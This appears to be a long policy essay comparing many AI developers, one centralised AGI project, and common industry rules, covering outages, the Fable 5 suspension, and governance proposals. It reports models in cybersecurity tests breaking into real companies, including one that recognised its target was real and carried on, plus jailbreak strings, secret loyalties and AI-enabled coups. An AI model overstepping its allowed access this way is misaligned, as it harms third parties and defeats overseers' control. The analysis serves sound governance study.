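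These results weaken the case for dispersal, because frontier models are the most accurate. Distillation could increase the overlap, since some new developers would then be copying the errors of existing models. Frazier's proposal that the industry research alignment techniques jointly has the same drawback. It would help newcomers, but if every developer adopted the same technique, they would all inherit any flaw in it.

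However, test questions are only a rough guide to more serious failures. In 2023, Zou and colleagues found strings of text that made small open-weight models answer harmful requests, then tried them on commercial models. The strings often worked on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 but rarely on Anthropic's Claude 2. These models are long out of date, but the experiment shows that a flaw can carry over from one company's model to another's without affecting every model equally.

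Some supporters of dispersal would go much further than adding a few frontier developers. Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monoliths*, propose replacing a few large general models with thousands of specialised ones. "Judge" models would rate the others on qualities such as factual accuracy or legality, and a "router" would send each question to the most suitable model. Several of the researchers work at Martian, a company that builds routers. *Beyond Monoliths* argues that specialists are easier to test because each handles a narrower range of questions, and that improving one can't damage the others.

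Quirke and colleagues support using several judges by citing Condorcet's jury theorem, a result about majority votes. If three judges are each right 90% of the time and make their errors independently, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. The correlated errors that Kim and colleagues measured undermine this argument, because two judges that share a mistake will outvote the third. The router is also a shared component, so if one company's router handles most questions, its failure would cut off thousands of models at once.

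### One contractor and three developers

Irregular, an Israeli start-up that tests the hacking skills of AI models, works for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. In 2026, models from Anthropic, Meta and Google all broke into outside companies' systems during Irregular's tests.

The three breaches that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July all involved Irregular's test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises and had been told they had no internet access. They did have access, because of what Anthropic describes as a misunderstanding with Irregular. The models therefore mistook the real systems they found for part of the exercise.

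The most serious breach happened because the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the simulated company, found the real one, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another exercise, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company whose credentials the model then stole and used. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

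Meta disclosed a similar breach on 5 August. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, and Irregular called it the same problem that Anthropic had just reported (Gold, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 also altered the victim's internal systems, according to a report by The Information cited in The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*.

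Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini guessed passwords in one case and found login details in a public repository in the other two. Irregular told Sabin that the cause was the same as in the other developers' incidents. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Irregular had earlier said that the fictional company's name matched a real internet domain because of human error.

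The three developers compete and trained their models separately, but mistakes by one contractor, Irregular, led to break-ins by all of their models. Irregular corresponds to the shared component in the invented example. Counting developers would not have revealed this shared dependence, and adding a fourth developer that also hired Irregular would have added more victims.

Irregular argued that the public cases it had seen weren't materially separate incidents, because they came from a single test scenario. Woodward, a critic quoted by The Record, answered that a shared cause doesn't make several break-ins one incident. Anthropic's account supports him, since it describes three different scenarios. Counting by cause gives one failure, while counting by harm gives up to seven, so the choice affects any measure of risk. The companies haven't named the victims, so some could be the same and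 the true number may be lower.

The models behaved differently after getting online. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real and carried on in all four runs. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, then convinced itself that it wasn't. The internal Anthropic model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, and Google says Gemini did the same. Having different models thus limited the damage somewhat, but it didn't prevent the break-ins. However, three of these four models come from Anthropic, which itself warns against reading much into a handful of uncontrolled cases.

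How the problem was discovered supports the case for having more people check. Anthropic's earliest incidents date from April, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed them at the time. OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic found the three incidents within two days and told Irregular, which informed the other developers in late July. If OpenAI had been the only developer, no rival could have learned from its disclosure.

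But this worked only because OpenAI and Anthropic published what they found. Google told The Wall Street Journal that its incidents didn't warrant disclosure because they caused no harm. The public learned of them about seven weeks after Irregular notified the developers. Most of what is known about the Irregular cases also comes from the companies involved. Anthropic has since agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts and allows staff to share confidential information.

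Two other incidents that summer were separate failures with different causes. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face by exploiting an unknown flaw in their test environment, whereas Irregular's test environment had been left open by accident. Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions online during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the model had been given internet access on purpose. Even so, changing contractors would not have fully protected against such incidents.

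### Outages at shared suppliers

Ordinary infrastructure failures show the same dependence. On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud provider, disrupted services around the world for most of a day. By Amazon's account, an automated system had deleted the internet address of an important database service in its Northern Virginia region, so other software couldn't find it. The fault affected services as different as Snapchat, the messaging app Signal and the AI search engine Perplexity because they all relied on Amazon.

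On 18 November 2025, an outage at Cloudflare stopped many people from reaching either ChatGPT or Claude for several hours. Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites. A file used by its bot-detection system grew beyond the size its software could handle, and the software crashed. Someone who used both ChatGPT and Claude as a precaution against a cloud failure may still have lost both, because both websites relied on Cloudflare.

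A customer can't easily check whether developers share suppliers. It can ask a developer which cloud provider it uses, but the developer's suppliers have suppliers too, and contracts rarely list them all. Supporters of dispersal need many developers that also use different cloud providers, networks and testing contractors. This is harder to achieve than having many developers, because the AI industry's suppliers are even more concentrated than its developers.

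### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

When the US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, every user in the world lost access to both models on the same evening. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented. It reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on a Friday, gave no details of the security concern and applied even to the company's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The controls lasted 18 days.

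The suspension is a clear case of many users depending on one model. Customers who bought access through Amazon, Google or Microsoft lost it along with everyone else, because all three sold the same model. After the government lifted the controls, Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services first and promised to return it to the three clouds as quickly as possible, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 Worldwide As US Lifts Export Controls*.

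There is much less evidence about how much the suspension harmed users. Anthropic apologised for the disruption and called Fable 5 a commercial model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but it gave no figures for interrupted work or lost business. The model had been public for only three days, so few organisations can have depended on it, and "deployed to" may mean only that those people could use it. Anthropic's other models remained available. A suspension after a year of use would probably have been far more disruptive. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality, which suggests that it thought such orders could be issued again.

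Switching to another American developer would have helped only partly. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Customers could still use OpenAI's older GPT-5.5. But a government can restrict every developer on its territory at once. In that case, having more American developers would not help a customer abroad, who would need a developer in another country or a model they can run themselves.

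An open-weight model would have protected that customer best. A hospital that had downloaded one could have kept using it through both the suspension and the Cloudflare outage.

### More places where control can fail

An open-weight model can keep working without its developer. This is also the main objection to it, since a criminal's copy would keep working too. Every extra developer, open or closed, adds another place where control can fail.

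In the invented example, moving from one supplier to three cut the chance of a widespread failure from 10% to 2.8% but raised the chance of at least one failure from 10% to 27%. The chance of a widespread failure matters for outages and wrong answers, where the damage depends on how many people use the failing model. The chance of at least one failure matters for stolen weights or a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, where a single failure can do all the damage even if the other two developers were careful. Even people who agree on every probability will tend to want many developers if they fear outages and wrong answers more, and few if they fear theft or misuse more.

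Frazier accepts that having more frontier developers may make loss of control or the theft of weights more likely, but he argues that those harms are only potential, while a concentrated market is certain to stagnate. This is the weakest part of his argument, because stagnation is far from certain in a market this contested, and a small chance of catastrophe can be worse than guaranteed high prices and dull products.

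Narayanan and Kapoor respond more persuasively that capable models will spread anyway. Open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months, so limiting the number of developers may give up the benefits of having many in exchange for a short delay. They would focus on defences instead. Their argument is more convincing for some kinds of attack than others, because a hospital or a vaccine maker can't adapt as quickly as an email provider.

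Parth Asawa and Joseph Gonzalez share many of Konwinski's aims, but in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* they say they don't think publishing weights is enough. They concede that nobody can enforce safeguards on a model once its weights are public, and they expect a government that restricted Fable 5 despite its safeguards to reject an equally capable open model. Publishing only weaker models would avoid the danger, but it would leave the leading companies as powerful as before.

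Asawa and Gonzalez would therefore let outsiders check models without being able to copy them. New public-interest institutions would do frontier research, train independent experts and study companies' models through secure access to their inner workings, without releasing the weights. They compare this with medicine, where a company develops a drug but regulators and outside researchers help decide whether it works. They point out that an AI developer currently chooses which outsiders may test its model, what they may study and how much they may publish.

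This would give supporters of dispersal much of the checking they want, even with only three developers. It would not help a customer whose only supplier fails. The institutions would also be expensive, and the proposal calls for permanent funding from governments, companies and philanthropists. It acknowledges that several of today's frontier developers began with similar public aims and took on profit-seeking investors when research came to cost more than donors would pay. If the institutions had to get their computing power and access to models from those developers, they would also depend on the companies they were supposed to check.

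## The case for a single national or international project

Supporters of a centralised project want to end competition between developers, however many there are. They are mainly concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the research organisation Forethought defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can, and with superintelligence, which would be far more capable than any person. They expect competing companies to rush the last steps towards such systems and doubt that a company could protect the result from a foreign intelligence service.

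### Three proposals

The best-known proposal takes its name from the Manhattan Project, the secret US programme that built the atomic bomb. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a similar programme to develop AGI. It called for long government contracts and public money for the leading AI and data-centre companies, but didn't say whether they should merge. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the government would go further and gather the leading researchers in one secure project by 2027 or 2028. He and the commission both wanted the United States to reach AGI before China.

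A faithful copy of the Manhattan Project would be extremely closed. Cambridge researcher Belfield (2024) recounts in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the wartime US government hid the project's funding from the Vice President, the cabinet and Congress. Britain and Canada handed over research and scientists, but the United States kept them out of the decisions and refused them the bomb after the war. Belfield thinks a state-run AI project is very unlikely today. Buying the companies at market price would cost trillions of dollars, seizing them would meet strong legal and political opposition, and the US government has for decades had little practice at running anything so large.

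Belfield proposes a partnership between the US government, allied democracies and the leading AI and chip companies. He models it on the F-35 fighter programme, in which Lockheed Martin builds the aircraft under American leadership while allies share the cost and get technology and subcontracts according to what they pay. Allies would also bring resources the United States lacks, since companies in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan dominate much of the chip supply chain. The US government would make the decisions, and allies could object or leave but couldn't outvote it.

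The partnership would begin with a pilot. It would order the next generation of chips in advance, build one cluster in the United States protected by American security agencies, and train one frontier model there. If that worked, it would buy more chips and train larger models. Chip makers might eventually sell their best products only to the partnership, which would leave the remaining private projects little choice but to join.

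Belfield ranks a private, a national and an allied project on seven properties. He puts the allied project first on five, including safety and resistance to misuse, second to a national project on security, and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgments. One of his reasons for pooling money has also weakened since 2024. He expected frontier computing to cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which a company could spend only by risking its future. The five largest US technology firms together now invest that much in a year, though not only in AI.

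Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes a project modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries essential for making chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could buy in later. The project would hire one or more companies to do the work, and members would ban anyone else from training a model with more than 10²⁷ operations without the project's approval and supervision. That threshold is about twice Epoch AI's speculative estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4.

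The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to pass any ordinary decision alone and to block any major one. A major decision would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founding members, so at least five other founders would have to agree. Major decisions would include choosing the company, deploying a model, releasing its weights and setting limits on the AI's "constitution", the document that describes how it should behave. One such limit would prevent the AI from being loyal to a single person or country.

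Votes matter only if the American government accepts losing one, and half the data centres would be on its territory. The plan therefore includes physical safeguards, giving each founder access to a kill switch for the data centres and one encrypted part of the model's weights. Forethought concedes that the United States might refuse the shared kill switch, and suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those. This would constrain the United States much less, because it could keep using its own chips if other founders destroyed theirs.

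The project would have a temporary monopoly so that it could slow down for a few months if AI began to improve itself very quickly. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) also argues for putting several governments in charge, because after a large enough burst of self-improvement, the first project might be able to automate nearly the whole economy and disarm every other military. Its governing board would then in effect govern the world. Nobody knows how to design a world government well, so Forethought wants an interim arrangement among democracies. The draft treaty sets the deadline for renegotiating it at five years after AGI or 2045, whichever comes first.

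The Intelsat plan's author has since become more hesitant. He now thinks it more likely that AI's self-improvement will have modest effects, and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Either would weaken the case for a monopoly.

### Racing at home and racing with China

The most careful comparison of one project with several is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar. They consider merging the Western developers, meaning mostly American ones, or closing all but the leader. They call development centralised only if a single project trains new frontier models from scratch, so a government that licenses five developers has not centralised development, however strict the licences.

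A single Western project would have no Western rival to race against, although teams inside it might still compete. Davidson and Hadshar think the benefit could be small, because regulation might slow several developers almost as well. Competition can also improve safety when developers look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, or attract customers who want a safer product.

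One reader objected that no such competition on safety had appeared, and that companies had published research far from their products while keeping the most useful methods to themselves. He later pointed out that several developers had released models that blatantly lied to users, and that customers, himself included, had switched to them because they were more capable. In a reply that appears to be his, Davidson accepted the point but said that a government project would by default be little better. He still thought two projects were probably better than either one or six.

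A single project's effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Davidson and Hadshar assume that the United States has less reason to hurry the bigger its lead, so speeding up early could allow it to slow down later. A merger might produce such a lead, since Epoch AI's estimates suggest that the merged project could have three or four times as much computing power as OpenAI alone.

But a merged project might waste part of that advantage. It would probably be more bureaucratic than a company and try fewer ideas. Extra computing power also gives a shorter lead than one might expect from the amount, because followers like DeepSeek can catch up with far less of it. And if American politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they would find it hard to order a pause when one was most valuable.

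China's reaction could cancel whatever lead remained. Its government might merge its own developers, possibly faster than the United States could, or try harder to steal American weights. It might even blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'* (2025) quotes a similar argument from the former Google chief executive and his co-authors, who say that such a project assumes rivals will accept permanent inferiority or the risk of extinction, when they are more likely to act to prevent either.

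Belfield thinks including allies would help here. An American president could plan a surprise attack in secret, but would find it much harder to involve a dozen governments and companies without anyone noticing. A joint project would also have to tell its members when each training run begins and how much computing power it uses, and it could share some of that information with China as reassurance. This is a good argument for an allied project over a national one, but a weaker one that China would prefer an allied project to today's competing companies, because the project would still unite most of the world's chip industry against China.

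Some readers of Davidson and Hadshar saw a single project's likely bureaucracy as an advantage, because if merging the developers slowed AI progress, researchers would have longer to solve alignment. Others pointed out that one project is easier to stop than several because fewer people have to agree, and that its researchers could investigate a warning sign without worrying that a competitor would overtake them. Davidson and Hadshar agreed that stopping one project might be easier, but one of them didn't want a slowdown caused by general incompetence, which would also affect the safety work.

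### Whether one project is more secure than several

A single project has fewer security systems for an attacker to break into, and it could use the government's best protection. RAND, an American research institute, grades the security of AI weights from level 1 to level 5, and a developer needs level 4 or 5 to hold off a determined state. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached level 3. Reaching the top levels would require intrusive background checks, windowless secure rooms and bans on personal devices. He doubts that any company would adopt these measures on its own, because its staff could leave for a competitor with looser rules.

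Two years later, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano was still worried about security. In an interview quoted in thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), he said that if a frontier lab built a very powerful AI and delayed its release for safety reasons, there was a good chance that the system would leak or be stolen. Weak security would thus undermine a pause as well as a decision to withhold a finished model.

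Several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them, as another reader of Davidson and Hadshar argued using invented numbers. Suppose a spy agency has a 50% chance of stealing the weights from a single project. If it divides its effort among three projects, its chance against each might fall to 33%. But it needs only one success, and its chance of at least one is 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. For the three projects to be as safe as the single one, each would have to keep the agency's chance down to about 21%.

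The calculation assumes that the three attempts are independent, that any of the three models would serve the thief equally well, and that the total effort stays roughly constant. Davidson and Hadshar expect a single national project to attract more attacks, and sooner, before its defences are ready. The project could also be much larger than the companies it replaced. In their example, the government merges three labs of 100 people each and adds enough money for the project to employ 1,000, any of whom might be careless or a spy.

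Another reader thought this comparison unfair, because a spy's reward depends on the model's capability, and at any given capability a single project would be better protected. Davidson and Hadshar replied that the merger would itself change China's behaviour. If the United States put all its resources into one project, Chinese leaders would have more reason to believe that AGI was decisive and that the Americans meant to dominate with it. They would then try harder to steal a model from that project than an equally capable one from a private company.

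Several Soviet spies worked inside the Manhattan Project despite its secrecy. The most important was probably Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee with British citizenship. Belfield mentions him because the US government would fear similar spying in an allied AI project. Such a project would require the United States to extend the trust it already places in its closest intelligence partners to far more people.

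Davidson and Hadshar conclude that one project would probably make theft harder for criminals and weaker states, but might not make theft by China less likely, since China has the skill and the strongest motive. They also say the relevant question is whether several projects would be secure enough. One of them expected that the US government could bring two to five projects to level 4 and perhaps level 5. If so, most of the security argument supports government protection rather than a merger, though nobody has shown that the government could do this for even one project.

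### Abuse of power

A single project would concentrate power further, which is the effect Davidson and Hadshar are surest about. It would have more resources than any company has now. No rival would have the expertise to expose misconduct or the incentive to sell the public something better, so the project could keep its strongest systems to itself and sell weaker ones at a high price. It would also work more closely with the government, because a president could give more time to one project than to each of five.

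*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could help a small group seize power. Leaders could replace staff who might refuse an illegal order with AI systems personally loyal to them. Somebody could give AI systems secret loyalties, which are hidden instructions to favour one person or group whatever the official rules. Or a few people could have exclusive access to systems good at planning, hacking or fighting. A single project would make exclusive access easier to get and leave fewer outsiders able to detect a secret loyalty. However, racing can also help a plotter, because pressure from rivals gives a chief executive an excuse to skip the checks that would find a secret loyalty.

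Human cooperation has so far limited what rulers can do. In *These Parchment Barriers*, Dean Ball argues that governments have always needed soldiers and officials to obey and workers to pay taxes, and that AI could remove these needs. Ball runs a team at OpenAI but says the views are his own. A takeover could also happen without soldiers. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Hadshar described a future in which elections continue and voters grow richer while a few oligarchs decide everything important behind the scenes.

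*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and researchers solve alignment. The estimates have wide ranges and combine gut feeling with a simple model whose inputs are also gut feeling, so the 23% is one informed person's opinion. The ranking of the routes to such control may be more useful than the overall probability.

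Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%. A company would have to get past its own government, which can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it. Most of the remaining risk involves a head of government, and the two largest routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic leader teaming up with a leading AI company. A national project might reduce the first risk by keeping the democracies ahead. But it would deliberately bring a head of government and the leading developer together, which removes the government check that kept the company-only figure low. An allied project with real voting rights would do better if its members could enforce those rights.

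Davidson and Hadshar suggest reducing the danger by limiting a single project to training base models and testing their safety, while many private companies adapt the models and sell access to them. The project then couldn't charge the public monopoly prices or use its models for political lobbying. But these limits would be government policy, which the government could change, whereas a company that stops serving its customers loses them to a rival. Davidson and Hadshar have seen no plan that explains what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own rules.

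### How the risks compare

Davidson and Hadshar's firmest conclusion is that nobody should be confident that centralising AI development would be good. They think the overall effect is very unclear but probably negative, because centralising would concentrate power. They expect racing with China to intensify, regulation to handle much of the racing at home, and the government to be able to secure several developers, but they say they could be wrong about each. They also put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe through misalignment below 10%, and admit that a higher figure might change their conclusion.

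The main challenge in the discussion concerned this last risk. A reader compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are misaligned systems. More projects mean more draws, even if nobody is racing, and the reader believed that one bad draw could be fatal because destroying is easier than protecting. A reply from Davidson's side was that one good draw could save everybody, because a developer that solved alignment could share its method, use its AI to check other systems, or at least prove to regulators that safe development was possible.

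Davidson's example shows that the safer number of projects depends on how many AIs must be aligned. The example compares five projects, two of which have solved alignment, with a single project that has a 40% chance of solving it. If one aligned AI is enough to protect the world, the five projects are safe and the single one fails 60% of the time. If one misaligned AI is enough to destroy the world, the five projects fail because three of them are misaligned, while the single project still has a 40% chance of success. Davidson expects the first case to hold for the next few years but thinks the second could apply once AI can design weapons that would end civilisation.

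In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) regards central control of AI as a path to totalitarianism and wants many competing developers. But he draws a similar dividing line, saying that he would reconsider if he believed a model could by itself pose a material risk of human extinction. People who think such a model is close therefore have a reason to prefer a single project, and even Naam accepts that reason in principle.

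A second challenge was that several readers expected an American project to have leaders who neither understood nor cared about the dangers. One thought this drawback was so large that he stopped weighing the benefits. Davidson and Hadshar agree that whether either arrangement is done well matters much more than whether there is one project or several. A competent government could run a single project well or regulate five companies well, so the case for a merger is strongest if the government is good at running projects but bad at regulating, which would be unusual.

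### What governments have done instead

Supporters of a merger often say that it is inevitable, so it would be better to plan a good one now. Davidson and Hadshar doubt that it is inevitable. They argue that rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but that there is room for at least two if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to build. A government can also get the control it wants through contracts and regulation.

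As expected, the United States has so far adopted or considered measures that leave AI developers separate. President Trump signed an executive order in 2026 that set up voluntary evaluation of frontier models and early government access to them, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. A draft bill from two members of the House of Representatives would make frontier developers hire licensed auditors to judge whether their precautions against catastrophe were adequate. House Democrats signalled strong opposition, and the Republican leadership was reportedly sceptical. In September the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on their companies' internal controls.

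The June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed that the government can stop a private developer's models within hours without owning the company. It also supports readers' worries about the government's competence. In *AI #175*, thezvi complained that the system was still entirely ad hoc and that the order had rested on a misunderstanding. Allies had no say in the order and waited longer to regain access to Mythos 5, which is a poor start for a project that would depend on their trust.

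Proposals for part-ownership of AI companies are the closest the United States has come to a national project. Transformer reports that senior officials discussed taking shares in major AI companies and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested giving some to the government. By July OpenAI was discussing a 5% stake, according to thezvi. A small stake would not reduce racing, because the developers would still compete, and it would give the government a financial interest in the success of companies it is supposed to restrain.

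## The case for a few developers bound by common rules

Supporters of common rules would keep AI developers as separate companies but set limits that apply to all of them. They hope to keep the benefits of competition while removing the main reason to cut corners, which is that a careful company falls behind a careless one.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the developers' situation to the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. Each developer might prefer a general slowdown to a race, but each gains by carrying on whatever the others do, so they all carry on. Under a common rule, a company could slow down without falling behind.

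Such a rule is easier to agree on when there are few developers. If every pair had to negotiate separately, three developers would need three agreements, eight would need 28 and fifty would need 1,225. A regulator could impose the rule without these negotiations, but it would still have to monitor every company.

Some supporters also think competition can be useful. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a company with good safety practices can lead its rivals to improve theirs. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in that practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the effect but suspects that some recruits name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Amodei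 admits that commercial pressure to cut corners is very real, and that a company that leads in order to set an example also speeds up the whole field.

### Proposals from July to November 2026

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body in July. It would be modelled on FINRA, the private, industry-funded organisation that polices American brokerages and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Developers would share new models with the body up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026) reports that the body would create benchmarks for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity. If it found major risks, it could coordinate a slowdown,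 according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026).

Hassabis hoped to have the body running by the end of the year. Peers reports in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella both praised the idea. But FINRA has power because American brokerages generally have to join it to deal with the public, and a voluntary body would have no such hold over AI developers. Testing a model in the last month before release would also be too late for incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during an internal evaluation.

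Two weeks later, employees of the leading developers published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison later counted 1,324. The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety Anca Dragan (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

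The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for "deliberately" pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research on their successors. One such tool might let an inspector tell whether a data centre is running a larger training job than its owner has declared. The letter doesn't call for an immediate slowdown, which probably helped it attract so many senior signatories, since people can want the ability to slow development without agreeing on when to use it.

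In August the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposed domestic rules under which third parties would estimate risk and the government would cap it. This would take the most important judgement away from the developers. But nobody has a reliable way to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, so a developer near the cap would have good reason to dispute the estimate.

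Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) made September's most detailed case for slowing down and gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face attack. Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of agents, no better behaved but more capable, could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

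He proposed three steps, not necessarily in this order:

1. Each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, who check its training processes as well as its finished models and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

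Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once. Because these evaluators would work inside the company throughout training, they might catch dangers that Hassabis's pre-release test would miss. Amodei wants developers to take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders to confirm that they have, but he doesn't want to stop training. He thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about misbehaviour from them, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

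Altman agreed that developers need to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. xAI's Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither reply endorses the whole plan. Altman's promise covers only the first step, and Musk promised nothing. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* lists three rival leaders as supporters: Altman, Musk and Hassabis. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg is not on that list, but he signed the White House accord two weeks later and called it a starting point for industry-wide standards.

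By November Amodei wanted legislation, and his second essay outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier more generally. He presents these as a minimum, according to thezvi, and opposes a broad federal law that would stop the states from going further.

### The White House accord

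The nearest thing to a common rule so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI.) President Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

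IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* describes four layers of protection. Each company sets up internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. These controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work and that problems are fixed. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the safeguards. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board oversees the process and receives the reports. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices.

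The accord has no penalties and no limit on how fast anyone may develop AI. The auditors report to the company's own board, which can learn of a problem without the public or competitors hearing about it. Trump called the accord "morally" binding and stressed that the industry would police itself, according to The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Asked why the rules shouldn't be tougher, he said that the chief executives "love" America.

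The voluntary commitments may still carry some legal weight. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) says that such commitments can gradually shape what people consider reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. A developer facing a negligence claim might then have to explain why it had no external auditor when its rivals did. The text also leaves open the possibility of turning the commitments into law.

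In October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, its task is to coordinate federal work so that America keeps its lead in AI. That is an awkward task for officials who also have to press America's AI companies to be cautious.

Members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December and set the first deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The companies are also to announce by then how they will put their internal controls in place. They committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date. Meeting these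 deadlines would show that the companies had set up the required teams, auditors and controls, but an audit could still be superficial.

### Agreements among rivals

American courts usually treat an agreement among competitors to limit output as illegal, much like price fixing. An agreement to delay better models could look like a limit on output, whatever its motive. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes real concern inside frontier developers that cooperating on safety would bring scrutiny from competition authorities at home and abroad. Anthropic had asked regulators for guidance on what they would permit.

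An article in Lawfare argues that even uncertainty about the law discourages cooperation, and that this problem is most acute for a coordinated pause. It quotes a market-leading company as expecting to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. The company can't easily arrange this itself, because it would have to discuss the timing of product releases with its competitors.

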